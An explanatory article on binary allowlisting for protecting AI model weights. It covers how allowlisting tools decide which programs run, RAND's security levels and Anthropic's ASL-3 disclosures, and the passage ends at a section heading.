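# Binary allowlisting on devices with access to AI model weights

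## How allowlisting decides which programs may run

Binary allowlisting is a security control that lets a computer run only the programs on an approved list. A binary is a program file that the computer can execute directly, and the control blocks every unapproved binary, harmful or not. It is called "application whitelisting" in older texts and "application control" in some current guidance. *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as SP 800-167, defines the list as the applications and components, such as libraries and configuration files, that may be present or active on a machine under a well-defined baseline. AI developers use the control on endpoints (the laptops, phones and workstations that people work on) to make it harder for attackers to reach their model weights.

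Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The weights sit on servers in a data centre, but engineers need to reach those servers for their work, and they do it from laptops. The laptop holds passwords, access tokens and login keys, it often has a session open, and the company's network trusts it. An attacker who gets a program running on the laptop can use all of that. Many intrusions begin when someone runs a file they shouldn't have, such as a fake installer or an email attachment. Allowlisting is meant to stop such files from running.

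### One launch, step by step

Allowlisting tools are available for macOS, Windows and Linux. Santa is an open-source agent for macOS that Google built and North Pole Security now maintains. App Control for Business is part of Windows, and Red Hat's Linux distribution offers fapolicyd (File Access Policy Daemon).

When an engineer opens a downloaded file that looks like an update for a video-call program, the operating system holds the launch before any of the file's code runs. On a Mac, a system extension watches for launches and uses a local database to decide whether to allow them, according to North Pole Security's *Santa*. On Linux, the system waits for a daemon called fapolicyd to approve nearly everything, including the core system libraries. Attaching a debugger to the daemon can therefore lock up the whole machine, and the manual page, ManKier's *fapolicyd*, warns administrators never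 to do so.

Next, the tool identifies the file by its hash (a fingerprint calculated from its contents), its digital signature or the folder it is in. Then it looks for a matching rule.

The order of that search differs between tools. According to North Pole Security's *Binary Authorization*, Santa starts with rules for one exact version of a program, works up to rules that cover a whole publisher, and applies the first rule that matches. An administrator can therefore allow everything from one software company but block its cloud-storage app, or do the reverse. App Control checks deny rules first, and Microsoft's *App Control Admin Tips & Known Issues* states that allow rules cannot override them. App Control then checks the allow rules, then any mark that a trusted installer has left on the file, and then, if the administrator has switched this on, the file's reputation with Microsoft's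 cloud service. It blocks any file that none of these checks allows.

The engineer's fake update matches nothing on the allowlist, so the tool blocks it. Santa can show a window naming the program it blocked, while Linux gives a shorter message. In a demonstration from Red Hat's *Blocking and allowing applications by using fapolicyd*, a user copies `ls`, the standard command for listing files, into a temporary folder, tries to run the copy, and gets the error "Operation not permitted". The copy has the same contents as the original, but fapolicyd trusts files that the system's package manager has installed, and the package manager did not install this copy.

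Finally, the tool logs the event. App Control writes to a Windows event log, and fapolicyd sends a record to the Linux audit system, where records appear only if the administrator has loaded at least one audit rule. Santa and App Control also cache decisions to allow a file, so later launches of that file are faster. App Control discards the cached decision when the policy changes.

### Hash, signature or folder

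An allowlist's strength depends mostly on how its rules recognise a program, which can be by cryptographic hash, signature or path. A hash is a fixed-length value calculated from the file, and changing a single byte of the file gives a different value. The developer creates a signature with a private key, and a certificate ties that key to a named company. A path is the file's location on the disk.

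| The rule names | What it lets run | How someone could abuse it | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hash | One version of one file | An old version with a known flaw keeps running until someone deletes its hash | A new entry for every update |
| A signed program (publisher plus program name) | That program in all its versions | By stealing the publisher's signing key, or by bringing in an old, flawed version | Little |
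| A publisher or its certificate | Everything the publisher signs | As above, and with any other program from the same publisher | A change when a publisher is new or its certificate changes |
| A folder | Whatever is in the folder | By putting a file there | Almost none |

Sedgewick and colleagues judge that combining hashes and signatures generally gives the most accurate control, but they concede that the upkeep can be a heavy burden. Allowlisting tools offer compromises between accuracy and upkeep. App Control, formerly Windows Defender Application Control, can tie a publisher rule to a minimum version number, which blocks old, flawed releases. Microsoft's *Understand Windows Defender Application Control (WDAC) policy rules and file rules* gives the example of a department that allows its suppliers' software by publisher and uses a hash for one unsigned in-house program. Updates then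 require a new rule only for the in-house program.

A signing rule can keep allowing programs signed with a stolen key even after the issuing authority revokes the certificate. Santa's certificate rules check neither revocation nor expiry, so they keep matching until an administrator removes them. App Control has an option to treat programs with revoked certificates as unsigned.

Folder rules, which allow programs based on their location, are the loosest. Sedgewick and colleagues call a path used alone a very weak attribute, but a stronger one if only administrators can write to the folder. App Control checks for this restriction when a program launches, unless someone turns the check off. Wildcards can still match unintended locations. Microsoft gives an example of a pattern meant for a software-distribution cache that also matches a file several levels down in a user's downloads folder,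 under a directory called "Malware".

By default, fapolicyd is closer to a folder rule than its documentation may suggest. Its database stores a hash for each trusted file, and Red Hat writes that a file loses its trust when its contents change, but the same chapter states that the tool does no integrity checking by default. With hash checking turned on, the system in Red Hat's test refuses to run a system command that someone has overwritten with the contents of another. Oracle's *About the Trust Database* advises customers to leave the checks off because they raise the risk of the system locking up. An attacker would usually need administrator rights to overwrite a system file, but two companies running fapolicyd can still have quite different protection, depending on whether they turn hash checking on.

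### A developer who compiles forty times a day

Ordinary office software changes every few weeks, but software developers, who make up much of an AI company's staff, produce new programs all day. Each time a developer compiles changed code, the result is a new file that an allowlist can't distinguish from unknown malware.

As a hypothetical example, a developer who compiles 40 times a day and changes something each time produces 40 files, each with a new hash. A team of 20 such developers produces 4,000 new hashes in a five-day week.

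With hash rules alone, someone has to approve 4,000 files a week. At two minutes each, that takes about 133 hours, more than three full-time jobs, and developers have to wait for the approvals. The company could automate them, but a system that approves every file on request hardly restricts which programs may run.

A single signing rule replaces the 4,000 approvals. The company issues its own signing key, as Sedgewick and colleagues suggest for internal applications, and the build script signs every file it produces. But each laptop must be able to use the key 40 times a day, so an attacker who compromises one laptop may be able to sign malware too, and every machine with the rule will accept the signature.

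Santa handles this by trusting the compiler. The administrator marks the last tool in the build process as trusted, usually the linker (which joins compiled pieces into one program) or Apple's signing tool. Whenever that tool writes a file, Santa checks whether the file is a Mac executable and, if so, creates a rule allowing it to run. The rule lasts six months and works only on that machine. For our developer, Santa would create 40 rules a day, or about 5,200 over six months of working days, and the developer wouldn't have to request approval for any of them.

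This looks like the best of the three for development work. If a malicious program gets approved on one laptop, the approval doesn't carry over to others, as it would with a shared signing key. But the rule approves whatever the marked tool produces, without checking the source code. If a developer downloads and compiles a package containing hostile code, Santa will approve the result. And if an administrator marked the wrong tool, such as one that only copies files, Santa would in effect approve every program that tool copied.

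The cruder alternative is to exempt the folder where builds are saved. Red Hat shows how to do this with a one-line fapolicyd rule. On Windows, the administrator would first have to disable the check described above, since a developer must be able to write to the build folder. On either system, anything an attacker puts in that folder will run.

### Monitoring, enforcing and approving

All three tools can run without blocking unknown programs. Sedgewick and colleagues call this audit mode, in which the tool only records programs that are not on the list, so it can log malware but cannot stop it. In enforcement mode, the tool blocks those programs. The two modes are named "audit" and "enforced" in App Control, and fapolicyd's non-blocking mode is named "permissive".

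Santa has three modes. Monitor mode lets unknown programs run and blocks only those with an explicit block rule, so it works only as a blocklist. Lockdown mode blocks all unknown programs. Standalone mode holds an unknown program until the user approves it with a fingerprint, a security key or a password, then saves a rule so the user doesn't have to approve it again. This stops programs from starting silently in the background, but it protects much less against a fake installer, because the attacker has already fooled the user who gives the approval. A company's statement that it "runs Santa" on its laptops therefore doesn't establish whether unknown programs can run on them.

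Administrators nearly always begin by monitoring, because they don't know everything their colleagues run. Microsoft recommends deploying every policy change in audit mode first, to one group of devices at a time. Audit mode still has some side effects. Some Windows script engines run code with fewer privileges in this mode, and a few restrictions on .NET programs stay in force.

Administrators then use the log from the monitoring period to write new rules. Microsoft's *Use audit events to create App Control policy rules* describes one procedure. An administrator installs and runs the wanted program on a device in audit mode and checks that the events appear. A command turns those events into draft rules, which identify a program by publisher and file name if it is signed and by hash if it isn't. The log records whatever ran, which may include malware, so the administrator deletes any rule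 for software that should not run, then merges the rest into the main policy or issues them as a supplement. An allowlist can also start from a scan of an existing machine, which could pick up malware too, so Sedgewick and colleagues recommend scanning only a freshly built machine that no user has touched.

Approving everything by hand would be slow, and a security patch that isn't on the list may fail to run. So the tools can automatically approve software from certain sources. Anything that an administrator installs through Red Hat's package manager becomes trusted in fapolicyd. Microsoft offers the same for apps that a company distributes through Microsoft's device-management service, Intune, which tags them as coming from a known source. However, Sedgewick and colleagues warn that an attacker who compromises a trusted source could compromise the machines that rely on it.

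### Controls that resemble allowlisting

If an attacker writes a new program for stealing passwords and sends it to one engineer, an enforcing allowlist blocks it from running. Several other controls that companies often mention alongside allowlisting in their statements would treat the program differently.

Blocklisting allows every program except those on a forbidden list. Traditional antivirus software works this way, and it would probably let the password stealer through because nobody has seen it before. Sedgewick and colleagues wrote in 2015 that allowlisting can be significantly more effective than antivirus software against unknown malware, which matters because attackers increasingly tailor malware to their targets.

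Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is software that records what programs do and flags or stops suspicious behaviour. It would let the password stealer start and might catch it reading the browser's saved logins, but the passwords may already have left the machine by then. EDR can monitor what happens in memory after a program launches, while most allowlisting tools only check files on the disk. An allowlist won't stop an attacker who uses only approved programs, but EDR may still flag the unusual behaviour.

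A company can also compare a laptop with a known-good system image, a reference copy of what should be on the machine. The next comparison would flag the password stealer as a file that isn't in the image, but the program may have run hours earlier.

Build provenance is a signed record that a particular build system produced a program from particular source code. The password stealer has no such record, but neither does most of the software an engineer installs from outside the company, so checking for one suits servers that run the company's own software better than it suits laptops. North Pole Security uses "binary authorization" as another name for allowlisting on Macs, while elsewhere the term often means a provenance check on servers. A company can therefore truthfully report that it has binary authorization while letting its employees' laptops run any program.

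## What RAND's security levels require

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and five co-authors for the research organisation RAND, sets out five security levels, SL1 to SL5. For each level, it lists the measures a developer would need to protect its weights from a particular class of attacker. Strict allowlisting first appears at SL4, the level for stopping most operations by leading state-backed hackers. But RAND asks for weaker controls on software from SL1 onwards, and those at SL3 come close to an allowlist.

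RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six information security specialists in government. They used these interviews and published cases to list 38 ways to get at model weights, from cracking passwords to seizing a data centre by military force. They sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. An OC1 attack is roughly what one person with some security expertise could manage in several days on a budget of up to $1,000. OC3 includes criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees, and OC5 is the handful of operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities.

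### How RAND matched measures to attackers

Each security level corresponds to one class of attacker, so a company at SL3 should be able to stop an OC3 attack. To decide which measures belong at which level, RAND asked the experts how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each kind of attack, and turned the answers into scores from 1 (at most a 20% chance) to 5 (more than 80%). Each score is for a single operation against an average technology company with only SL1 protection.

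A measure against an attack then belongs at the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1 for that attack. For example, placing an agent among a company's job candidates scores 1 for OC1 to OC3, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5, so defences against planted candidates start at SL4. Bribing an employee scores 4 for OC3, so defences against bribery start at SL3.

RAND revised the initial lists over several rounds with the experts to account for how measures interact and the need for backups when one fails. It describes this process as general engagement with feedback, not a strict formula.

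RAND gives no specific reason for putting strict allowlisting at SL4. The scoring rule alone would probably have put it lower, since attackers don't need a state's resources to run unauthorised code. RAND notes that ready-made toolkits let people with extremely limited expertise probe systems for known flaws. The burden on users seems a more likely explanation. RAND writes that SL4 involves significantly more compromises on productivity and convenience than the levels below it, and less burdensome tools such as antivirus software already offer some protection against the same attacks at SL1.

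### Software controls from SL1 to SL3

Each level includes everything from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main controls on software |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Antivirus or similar; a check on the reputation of important software before the company adopts it |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Faster security updates; integrated detection tools |
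| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | An inventory of all installed software; a blocklist; limits on installed software as a condition of network access |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups, in most of their standard operations | Strict allowlisting on devices with access; build provenance for all software |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in most of their top-priority operations | Software only from inside the company or from an extremely reliable source |

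At SL1 and SL2, employees can run more or less any software that the security tools don't block. The main change for laptops at SL2 is that they can no longer store the weights, because RAND requires developers to keep weights only on servers from this level up.

At SL3, the company has to track and manage all software on its devices. It must blocklist any program that it knows to be a problem, that breaks its policies, or that makes those policies hard to enforce, by uninstalling it or preventing it from running. This goes well beyond antivirus software, because even a harmless program can be blocklisted. A new and unknown program would still run until someone noticed it. The software inventory helps the company notice such programs and gives it much of what it would need to write an allowlist later.

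Devices must also comply with the company's security policies before they can join its network, and RAND's examples include "limitations on installed software". The rule applies to everything that connects, including printers and thermostats. If a company's policy permits only approved software, the rule works much like an allowlist, except that it stops the device from connecting rather than the program from starting. Malware could still start on a laptop and copy the passwords stored there before the next check.

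### Strict allowlisting at SL4

At SL4, only trusted applications may run on "devices with access". RAND doesn't define the phrase, but another SL4 measure applies to "all devices with access (server or employee)", so an engineer's laptop that can reach the weights almost certainly counts.

The company must thoroughly review a program's security before adding it to the list, to make sure it has no significant vulnerabilities. It must also keep the list up to date and remove programs it comes to suspect. These requirements are much stricter than those of most allowlists. A hash or signature rule identifies a program but doesn't establish that it is secure. A company that allows everything from a few large publishers has an allowlist, but it hasn't done the review that RAND describes.

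RAND allows an exception where "an important business need exists". It doesn't say who should decide whether such a need exists, or whether the company should isolate a program allowed under the exception. In an AI company, the exception matters most for machine-learning software. RAND warns that popular machine-learning platforms probably wouldn't pass a strict review because they depend on many other software packages. Each of these dependencies may have flaws, and an attacker can tamper with any of them. RAND cites a case from December 2022, when attackers compromised a dependency of the machine-learning platform PyTorch.

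According to RAND, a developer would need to make a very significant effort to secure such a platform or build its own alternative. It would be easier to invoke the business-need exception, since an AI company can hardly work without machine-learning software. But a company that did so would give the least scrutiny to some of the software that is hardest to secure. This seems to be the most important detail in RAND's text on allowlisting for judging a developer's claims, because two companies could both report strict allowlisting while treating their machine-learning software quite differently.

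SL4 also requires all software to meet Level 3 of SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a specification for proving how a program was built. RAND calls this a benefit but far from a guarantee. SLSA doesn't cover a program's dependencies, so the company has to verify those separately. SLSA also doesn't rule out malicious code that the supplier added on purpose.

RAND applies the same principle more tightly to the servers that use the weights. At SL4, developers should run models inside a trusted execution environment, an area of a chip that the rest of the computer can't read. Only audited and signed code, specified in advance, may run there. That code decrypts the weights, runs the model and releases only the model's response. The list of allowed code should be far easier to review than a laptop's, because the environment is used only to run the model. In mid-2024, RAND described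 this technology as nascent for AI chips and asked for it only "when available".

### Whether allowlisting really begins at SL4

RAND's own list suggests that companies don't need allowlisting until SL4, but at SL3 RAND also calls for the measures in NIST SP 800-171 or an equivalent. NIST SP 800-171 is a US standard for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. Its requirement on authorised software changed in the year RAND's report came out.

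RAND cites the January 2021 update of Revision 2, which lets an organisation either block unauthorised software with a blocklist or permit only authorised software with an allowlist. Revision 3, which NIST published in May 2024, requires an allowlist. Revision 2 was therefore in force for nearly all the time that RAND was working on the report.

A company that followed the version RAND cites could therefore reach SL3 with a blocklist, which fits RAND's other SL3 measures. A company that followed the newer version would need an allowlist one level earlier than RAND's own list suggests. It's unclear how many laptops this would affect, because RAND puts the standard under weight security rather than with the measures for the wider network, and the words "or equivalent" let the company meet it in another way. Strict allowlisting, with a security review for each new program, does not begin until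 SL4.

### How far to trust the levels

The levels rest on expert judgement. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, and RAND describes the scores as a "center of mass" of their opinions, not a mathematical average. The scores also assume that the victim has SL1 protection. The experts didn't score the same attacks against a company that had added allowlisting, so RAND has no figure for how much allowlisting alone reduces an attacker's chances.

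The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. At SL4 and SL5 they disagreed about basic questions. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The most controversial measures at these two levels were those that would significantly harm productivity, collaboration and culture. RAND doesn't name allowlisting among them, but it seems to belong there because it could keep popular machine-learning platforms off engineers' machines.

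The experts also found it easier to agree on which measures to include than on which ones provide most of the protection. Allowlisting's place on the list is decent evidence that specialists think it is worth having against state-backed attackers, but weak evidence of how much protection it adds.

RAND says that its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and that security teams should adapt them. A company could reach the same protection in another way, but it couldn't claim SL4 because of one control. RAND calls for four independent layers of security at SL4, each of which should hold even if all the others fail, and allowlisting would be at most part of one layer. A developer that allowlists programs on its laptops, as Anthropic says it does, may have met one SL4 measure and still be well short of SL4.

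### Two documents from 2026

In July 2026, RAND published a report on protecting the techniques and know-how behind AI models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 ways to steal these "algorithmic insights" and proposes five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5. A company first has to meet a suitable security level for its weights and then add the new measures, so the software controls from 2024 still apply.

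Laptops matter more for protecting insights than for protecting weights. A developer can keep weights on a few servers, but research code sits on engineers' own machines, so an attacker who gets into one laptop may find the insights there. At ISL1, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ask companies to run EDR on every device that stores insights and to turn off macros (small programs inside office documents) by default. At ISL2, engineers with access to insights may install browser extensions only from an approved list, and the company reviews each new extension.

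The browser extension allowlist is small and comes two levels below the strict allowlist in the 2024 report. It also closes a gap, because extensions run inside the browser and a tool that checks only which programs start would detect only an approved browser. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that the measures at ISL1 and ISL2 mostly build on established company practice, which suggests that an allowlist covering only one kind of software can be practical at the lower levels.

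For SL5, the 2024 report has just one item on where software may come from. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) goes into more detail. It is a preliminary draft, dated March 2026, from a non-profit task force that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It covers only measures that take years to prepare. Most of these are controls from NIST SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls, with added guidance for AI companies.

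One of these controls is allowlisting, which the catalogue calls "deny-all, permit-by-exception". The draft applies it most strictly in "Weight Enclaves", the parts of the network where systems have direct access to the most sensitive models. Code must pass testing and be cryptographically signed before it can run there. The draft also bans interactive coding, so a researcher can't type in a few lines and try them out.

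The rest of the SL5 network is more permissive. The authors expect AI models to write and run research experiments there, including code that hasn't passed full human review, but only in confined environments with limited privileges. Outside those environments, companies apply allowlisting "principles" while balancing security against the speed of development. Confinement is another way to accommodate a developer who compiles 40 times a day, because the company can let new programs run without approving each one, as long as they run where they can't reach the weights directly.

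Thiergart and colleagues also want the AI chips in an enclave to check signatures themselves, including on the small operations that make up a larger computation. They point out that this isn't enough, because an attacker who controls the host computer could run approved operations in an order that leaks the weights. To prevent this, they suggest that the chip's firmware could check that operations run in an approved sequence, or the company could permit only larger blocks of code that it has verified as a whole.

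The draft contains little about ordinary laptops, because the SL5 network has no connection to the outside world. Engineers would have to work on hardwired machines inside shielded rooms, with no wireless devices allowed. Malware on a home laptop would then have no network path to the weights, even if the laptop had no allowlist.

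## Anthropic's ASL-3 standard and what other developers disclose

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says it uses binary allowlisting as part of its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Security Standard. The standard is a goal for how well Anthropic protects its model weights, and allowlisting is one of more than 100 new controls the company introduced to meet it. Anthropic has described the goal fairly precisely but has published only one short paragraph on how its allowlisting works.

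### What the standard asks for

The ASL-3 standard is part of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from AI. Version 2.2, which took effect on May 14, 2025, applies the standard to models above certain capability thresholds. One threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic first applied the standard that month, when it released Claude Opus 4. It couldn't rule out that the model had crossed this threshold, though it hadn't determined that it had.

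Under the standard, Anthropic must be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The attackers in scope are:

- hacktivists, criminal hackers and organised cybercrime groups
- terrorist organisations
- corporate espionage teams
- employees who have no access to the systems that process the weights
- state-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques

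The attackers out of scope are:

- state-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic
- about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks from zero-days (flaws the software's vendor doesn't yet know about)
- insiders who have access to the systems that process the weights, or who can request it
- insiders whom a state has compromised

Version 2.2 widened the exclusion for insiders. Earlier versions explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

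The standard probably still covers the laptops of engineers who can get access to the weights, which are the laptops that matter most for weight security. The exclusion applies when one of these engineers decides to steal the weights, but not when a criminal gang breaks into the engineer's laptop, which is the kind of attack allowlisting is mainly useful against.

The standard doesn't strictly require allowlisting. Its passage on "lifecycle security", which concerns the software and hardware used to develop models, lists "binary authorization" among the measures that Anthropic expects to use in combination. Anthropic reprinted the standard in a May 2025 report, in an appendix labelled as a full quotation, but the item there is "binary allowlisting".

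The difference is probably just a change of name, though it could matter because binary authorization often means a check on server software. Anthropic was already using the term for laptops in October 2024, when it published a plan for its ASL-3 safeguards with an item headed "Binary authorization for endpoints". In the first version of the policy, Anthropic (2023) called for endpoints that run only allowed software.

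### What Anthropic discloses about its allowlisting

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company implemented the standard. Anthropic writes that it has "implemented binary allowlisting mechanisms", which, together with its EDR software, block "less sophisticated malware" on its devices. It adds that such controls have proved particularly effective across the industry, but it gives no test results of its own. In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic presents allowlisting as an established practice that it adopted from other security-conscious organisations.

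Anthropic considers six main routes of attack and lists allowlisting as a defense against one of them, compromised employee devices. Its examples of this route are malware in a compromised file, phishing for passwords and device theft. Allowlisting can block the malware, but it can't stop an employee from typing a password into a fake website.

The phrase "less sophisticated malware" is modest and a little odd, because a strict allowlist blocks any unapproved program, however sophisticated. Anthropic may mean that better attackers would avoid launching an unapproved program, for instance by exploiting an approved one. Or its allowlist may be loose enough that a skilled attacker could get a program onto it.

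The word "blocks" suggests that Anthropic enforces the list on at least some devices instead of only monitoring them. But Anthropic credits the blocking to allowlisting and EDR together, and EDR can block some malware without an allowlist. The sentence would be true whether Anthropic enforces its list on every laptop or only on a few and relies on EDR for the rest.

Anthropic doesn't disclose which product it uses, what share of its devices the product covers, whether the product runs in enforcement mode, or how many exceptions there are. It also doesn't say whether its rules identify programs by hash, signature or folder, or how it handles programs its own engineers compile.

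Some of this secrecy is reasonable. An attacker who knew that Anthropic's laptops ran any software signed by a particular publisher would know whose signing key to steal. But the share of laptops in enforcement mode would be much less useful to an attacker, and outsiders would probably learn more from it than from any other single figure.

In the report's only relevant passage on exceptions, Anthropic lists "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as continuing work, along with better metrics for whether it resolves exceptions on time. This refers to the whole set of controls, so it doesn't establish that allowlisting had exceptions in May 2025. It probably did, given how much new code engineers at an AI company compile.

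Other controls limit what an attacker could do from a compromised laptop, and the more reliable they are, the less security depends on the laptop's allowlist. An employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission then expires. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The weights are very large files, so a low enough limit would give the company time to notice a theft. In May 2025, Anthropic called these limits preliminary.

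### How this compares with RAND's SL4

RAND's SL4 also requires allowlisting. Anthropic still has the October 2024 plan on its policy page and labels it non-binding (Anthropic, 2026). The plan was more specific than the report that followed it.

| | RAND's SL4 (2024) | Anthropic's plan (October 2024) | Anthropic's report (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices covered | All devices with access | "Every endpoint" | "Anthropic devices", with no share given |
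| Review before approval | A thorough security review of each program, to rule out significant vulnerabilities | A "strict process" for software that needs local installation | Not described |
| Exceptions | Where there is an important business need | Not mentioned | Anthropic is working to reduce exceptions to its controls in general |
| Attackers | Leading state-backed groups | Mainly non-state groups | Mainly non-state groups; the allowlist and EDR block "less sophisticated malware" |

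Anthropic's plan covered more devices than RAND asks for, because it included laptops that can't reach the weights. The 2025 report doesn't repeat the words "every endpoint". Anthropic may have shortened the description, or it may not have finished the rollout. Since the plan was non-binding, an unfinished rollout wouldn't have broken a commitment.

The requirements for approving a program are harder to compare. Anthropic's "strict process" could mean a security review like the one Nevo and colleagues ask for, or that an employee fills in a form and the security team checks that the program comes from a known vendor. Either would keep out a fake installer, but only the security review would do much to keep out a well-known program with a serious flaw.

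Anthropic's ASL-3 standard differs most from RAND's SL4 in the attackers it covers. Anthropic doesn't claim to have reached SL4, and its standard excludes the targeted state operations that SL4 is meant to address. RAND's SL3, which addresses criminal syndicates and insiders, is a closer match. Anthropic appears to go further than the blocklist in RAND's SL3 measures, but its standard covers fewer insiders because it excludes those who can get access to the weights.

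### What outsiders can verify

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, decide whether the company meets the ASL-3 standard. They share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, and must reapprove the safeguards at least once a year.

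Anthropic writes that outside auditors reviewed its initial design for the ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements, but it doesn't describe what they found. The standard calls for plans to test a sample of controls in practice. For allowlisting, an auditor could pick 50 laptops at random and try to run an unapproved program on each. Publishing the results would answer most of the open questions without naming the allowlisting product.

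A public dispute in November 2025 showed how little outsiders can establish without such results. Habryka (2025) argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that Anthropic was breaking its own policy. The argument concerned data centres, not laptops. Anthropic promises protection against corporate espionage teams, but Claude runs in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If executives at one of these companies ordered a theft, their team could get physical access to machines holding the weights, and Habryka thought a competent team could then extract them.

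Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that Anthropic applies its ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deploys its models, including the cloud. He said it had made no exceptions for the deployments Habryka named, but wouldn't discuss specific partnerships. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, added that the scenario was out of scope because the policy excludes sophisticated insiders.

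Much of the argument was then about the meaning of "insider". Habryka took it to mean people who work at Anthropic. Karnofsky took it to include people at partner companies with authorised access to the weights, but the policy's definition refers to access to "systems that process model weights", which could cover far more people. Karnofsky couldn't explain the policy's wording. Karnofsky's impression was that Anthropic met the standard, including against partners' employees who have physical but not authorised access, but also said that the decision was someone else's and that others knew the details better.

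Habryka's reading of the policy seems the more natural one, but it doesn't establish that anyone could have stolen the weights. The policy's wording was public, but the relevant facts about the data centres weren't. Outsiders can't check the controls on Anthropic's laptops either.

Outside firms can assess such controls and publish their findings for others to debate. In the same discussion, one commenter pointed out that the security firm NCC Group had examined Amazon's claim that its staff can't reach customer data on its servers, and had found no gaps that would undermine it. Habryka doubted that this published assessment settled the matter for attackers with unlimited physical access.

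### What changed by late 2026

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the old policy set out the safeguards required at each capability level and committed Anthropic to pausing if it couldn't put them in place in time. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8. In it, Anthropic commits to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic training produce known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. The policy describes the security side of these protections only as "a number of noteworthy security controls" and links to the 2025 announcement that mentions allowlisting. It allows the specifics to change as long as the measures remain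 at least as robust, so Anthropic could replace allowlisting with something else and still comply.

For the same models, Anthropic recommends that all developers take precautions against opportunistic theft, "such as centralized controls on third-party applications and software updates". This is looser than allowlisting, since a company could meet it by managing updates centrally and blocking a few unwanted programs. For more dangerous models, Anthropic suggests security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", which would include RAND's strict allowlisting. But this is a recommendation for the industry, and Anthropic writes that it can't commit to following it unilaterally.

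Under the new policy, Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. If a report describes a safeguard, Anthropic must either keep to that description or report noteworthy changes. Readers could therefore rely more on a Risk Report's figure for how many laptops enforce the allowlist than on the same figure in a blog post.

The public reports have little room for such detail. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic gives model weight security less than a page in its chapter on known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. But Anthropic does disclose incomplete coverage elsewhere. A security commentary on the August report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company's offline monitoring doesn't yet cover all employees or all usage on sensitive clusters. Anthropic could describe its allowlisting coverage in the same way.

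The August report also disclosed the misuse of an API key, a credential that lets software send requests to a model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get the key and used it to reach models outside their assigned work. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip. Nobody took weights or breached the company's core networks, so the incident is not evidence that allowlisting failed.

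The new policy also provides for outside reviewers, who would see nearly unredacted Risk Reports and publish their comments. Anthropic must arrange such a review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if a report covers models that pass Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out important information. A separate review, about once a year, checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures but doesn't judge whether the security works.

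In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) aims to complete most of a list of security improvements by July 2027. The public summary of this goal doesn't include any specific control for laptops. As of October 2026, Anthropic promised to keep its existing protections at least as rigorous as they were, but wouldn't guarantee that they would work against future attackers.

Anthropic is also exploring isolated networks, which would make laptop security matter less. Its *Previous goals* (2026) includes a project to test how the company's research would work under extreme security, on isolated networks like the one in the draft SL5 standard. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototypes, and it planned to move some of the systems that run its models into isolated environments soon.

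### Google and other developers

Google's work on Santa is good evidence that the company has long had the expertise to run allowlisting on employees' computers, but it doesn't show how many of the people who work on Google's AI models run Santa in lockdown mode today.

Google's best-known use of the term "binary authorization" is for Binary Authorization for Borg, an internal system that checks whether software has gone through the required review and build process before it runs in Google's data centres. This makes it harder for one rogue employee to put altered code on a server that handles weights, but it doesn't restrict what that employee can open on a laptop.

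Microsoft, for its part, offers App Control to its customers, but that isn't evidence that its own AI researchers work under an enforced policy.

RAND writes in its 2026 report on protecting research insights that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at its lower security levels. This is a guess, and it doesn't cover strict allowlisting, which RAND places at a higher level.

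The same distinctions apply to any statement from OpenAI, Meta or xAI about server software or company-managed laptops. A company that says nothing about allowlisting may still enforce a strict allowlist on its laptops and prefer not to advertise it.

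## What allowlisting misses and what it costs

An enforced allowlist stops ordinary unapproved programs, which is easy to confirm by trying to run one. It's harder to establish how often attackers need such programs, and how much protection remains after a company makes the exceptions its staff need.

### Evidence that allowlisting works

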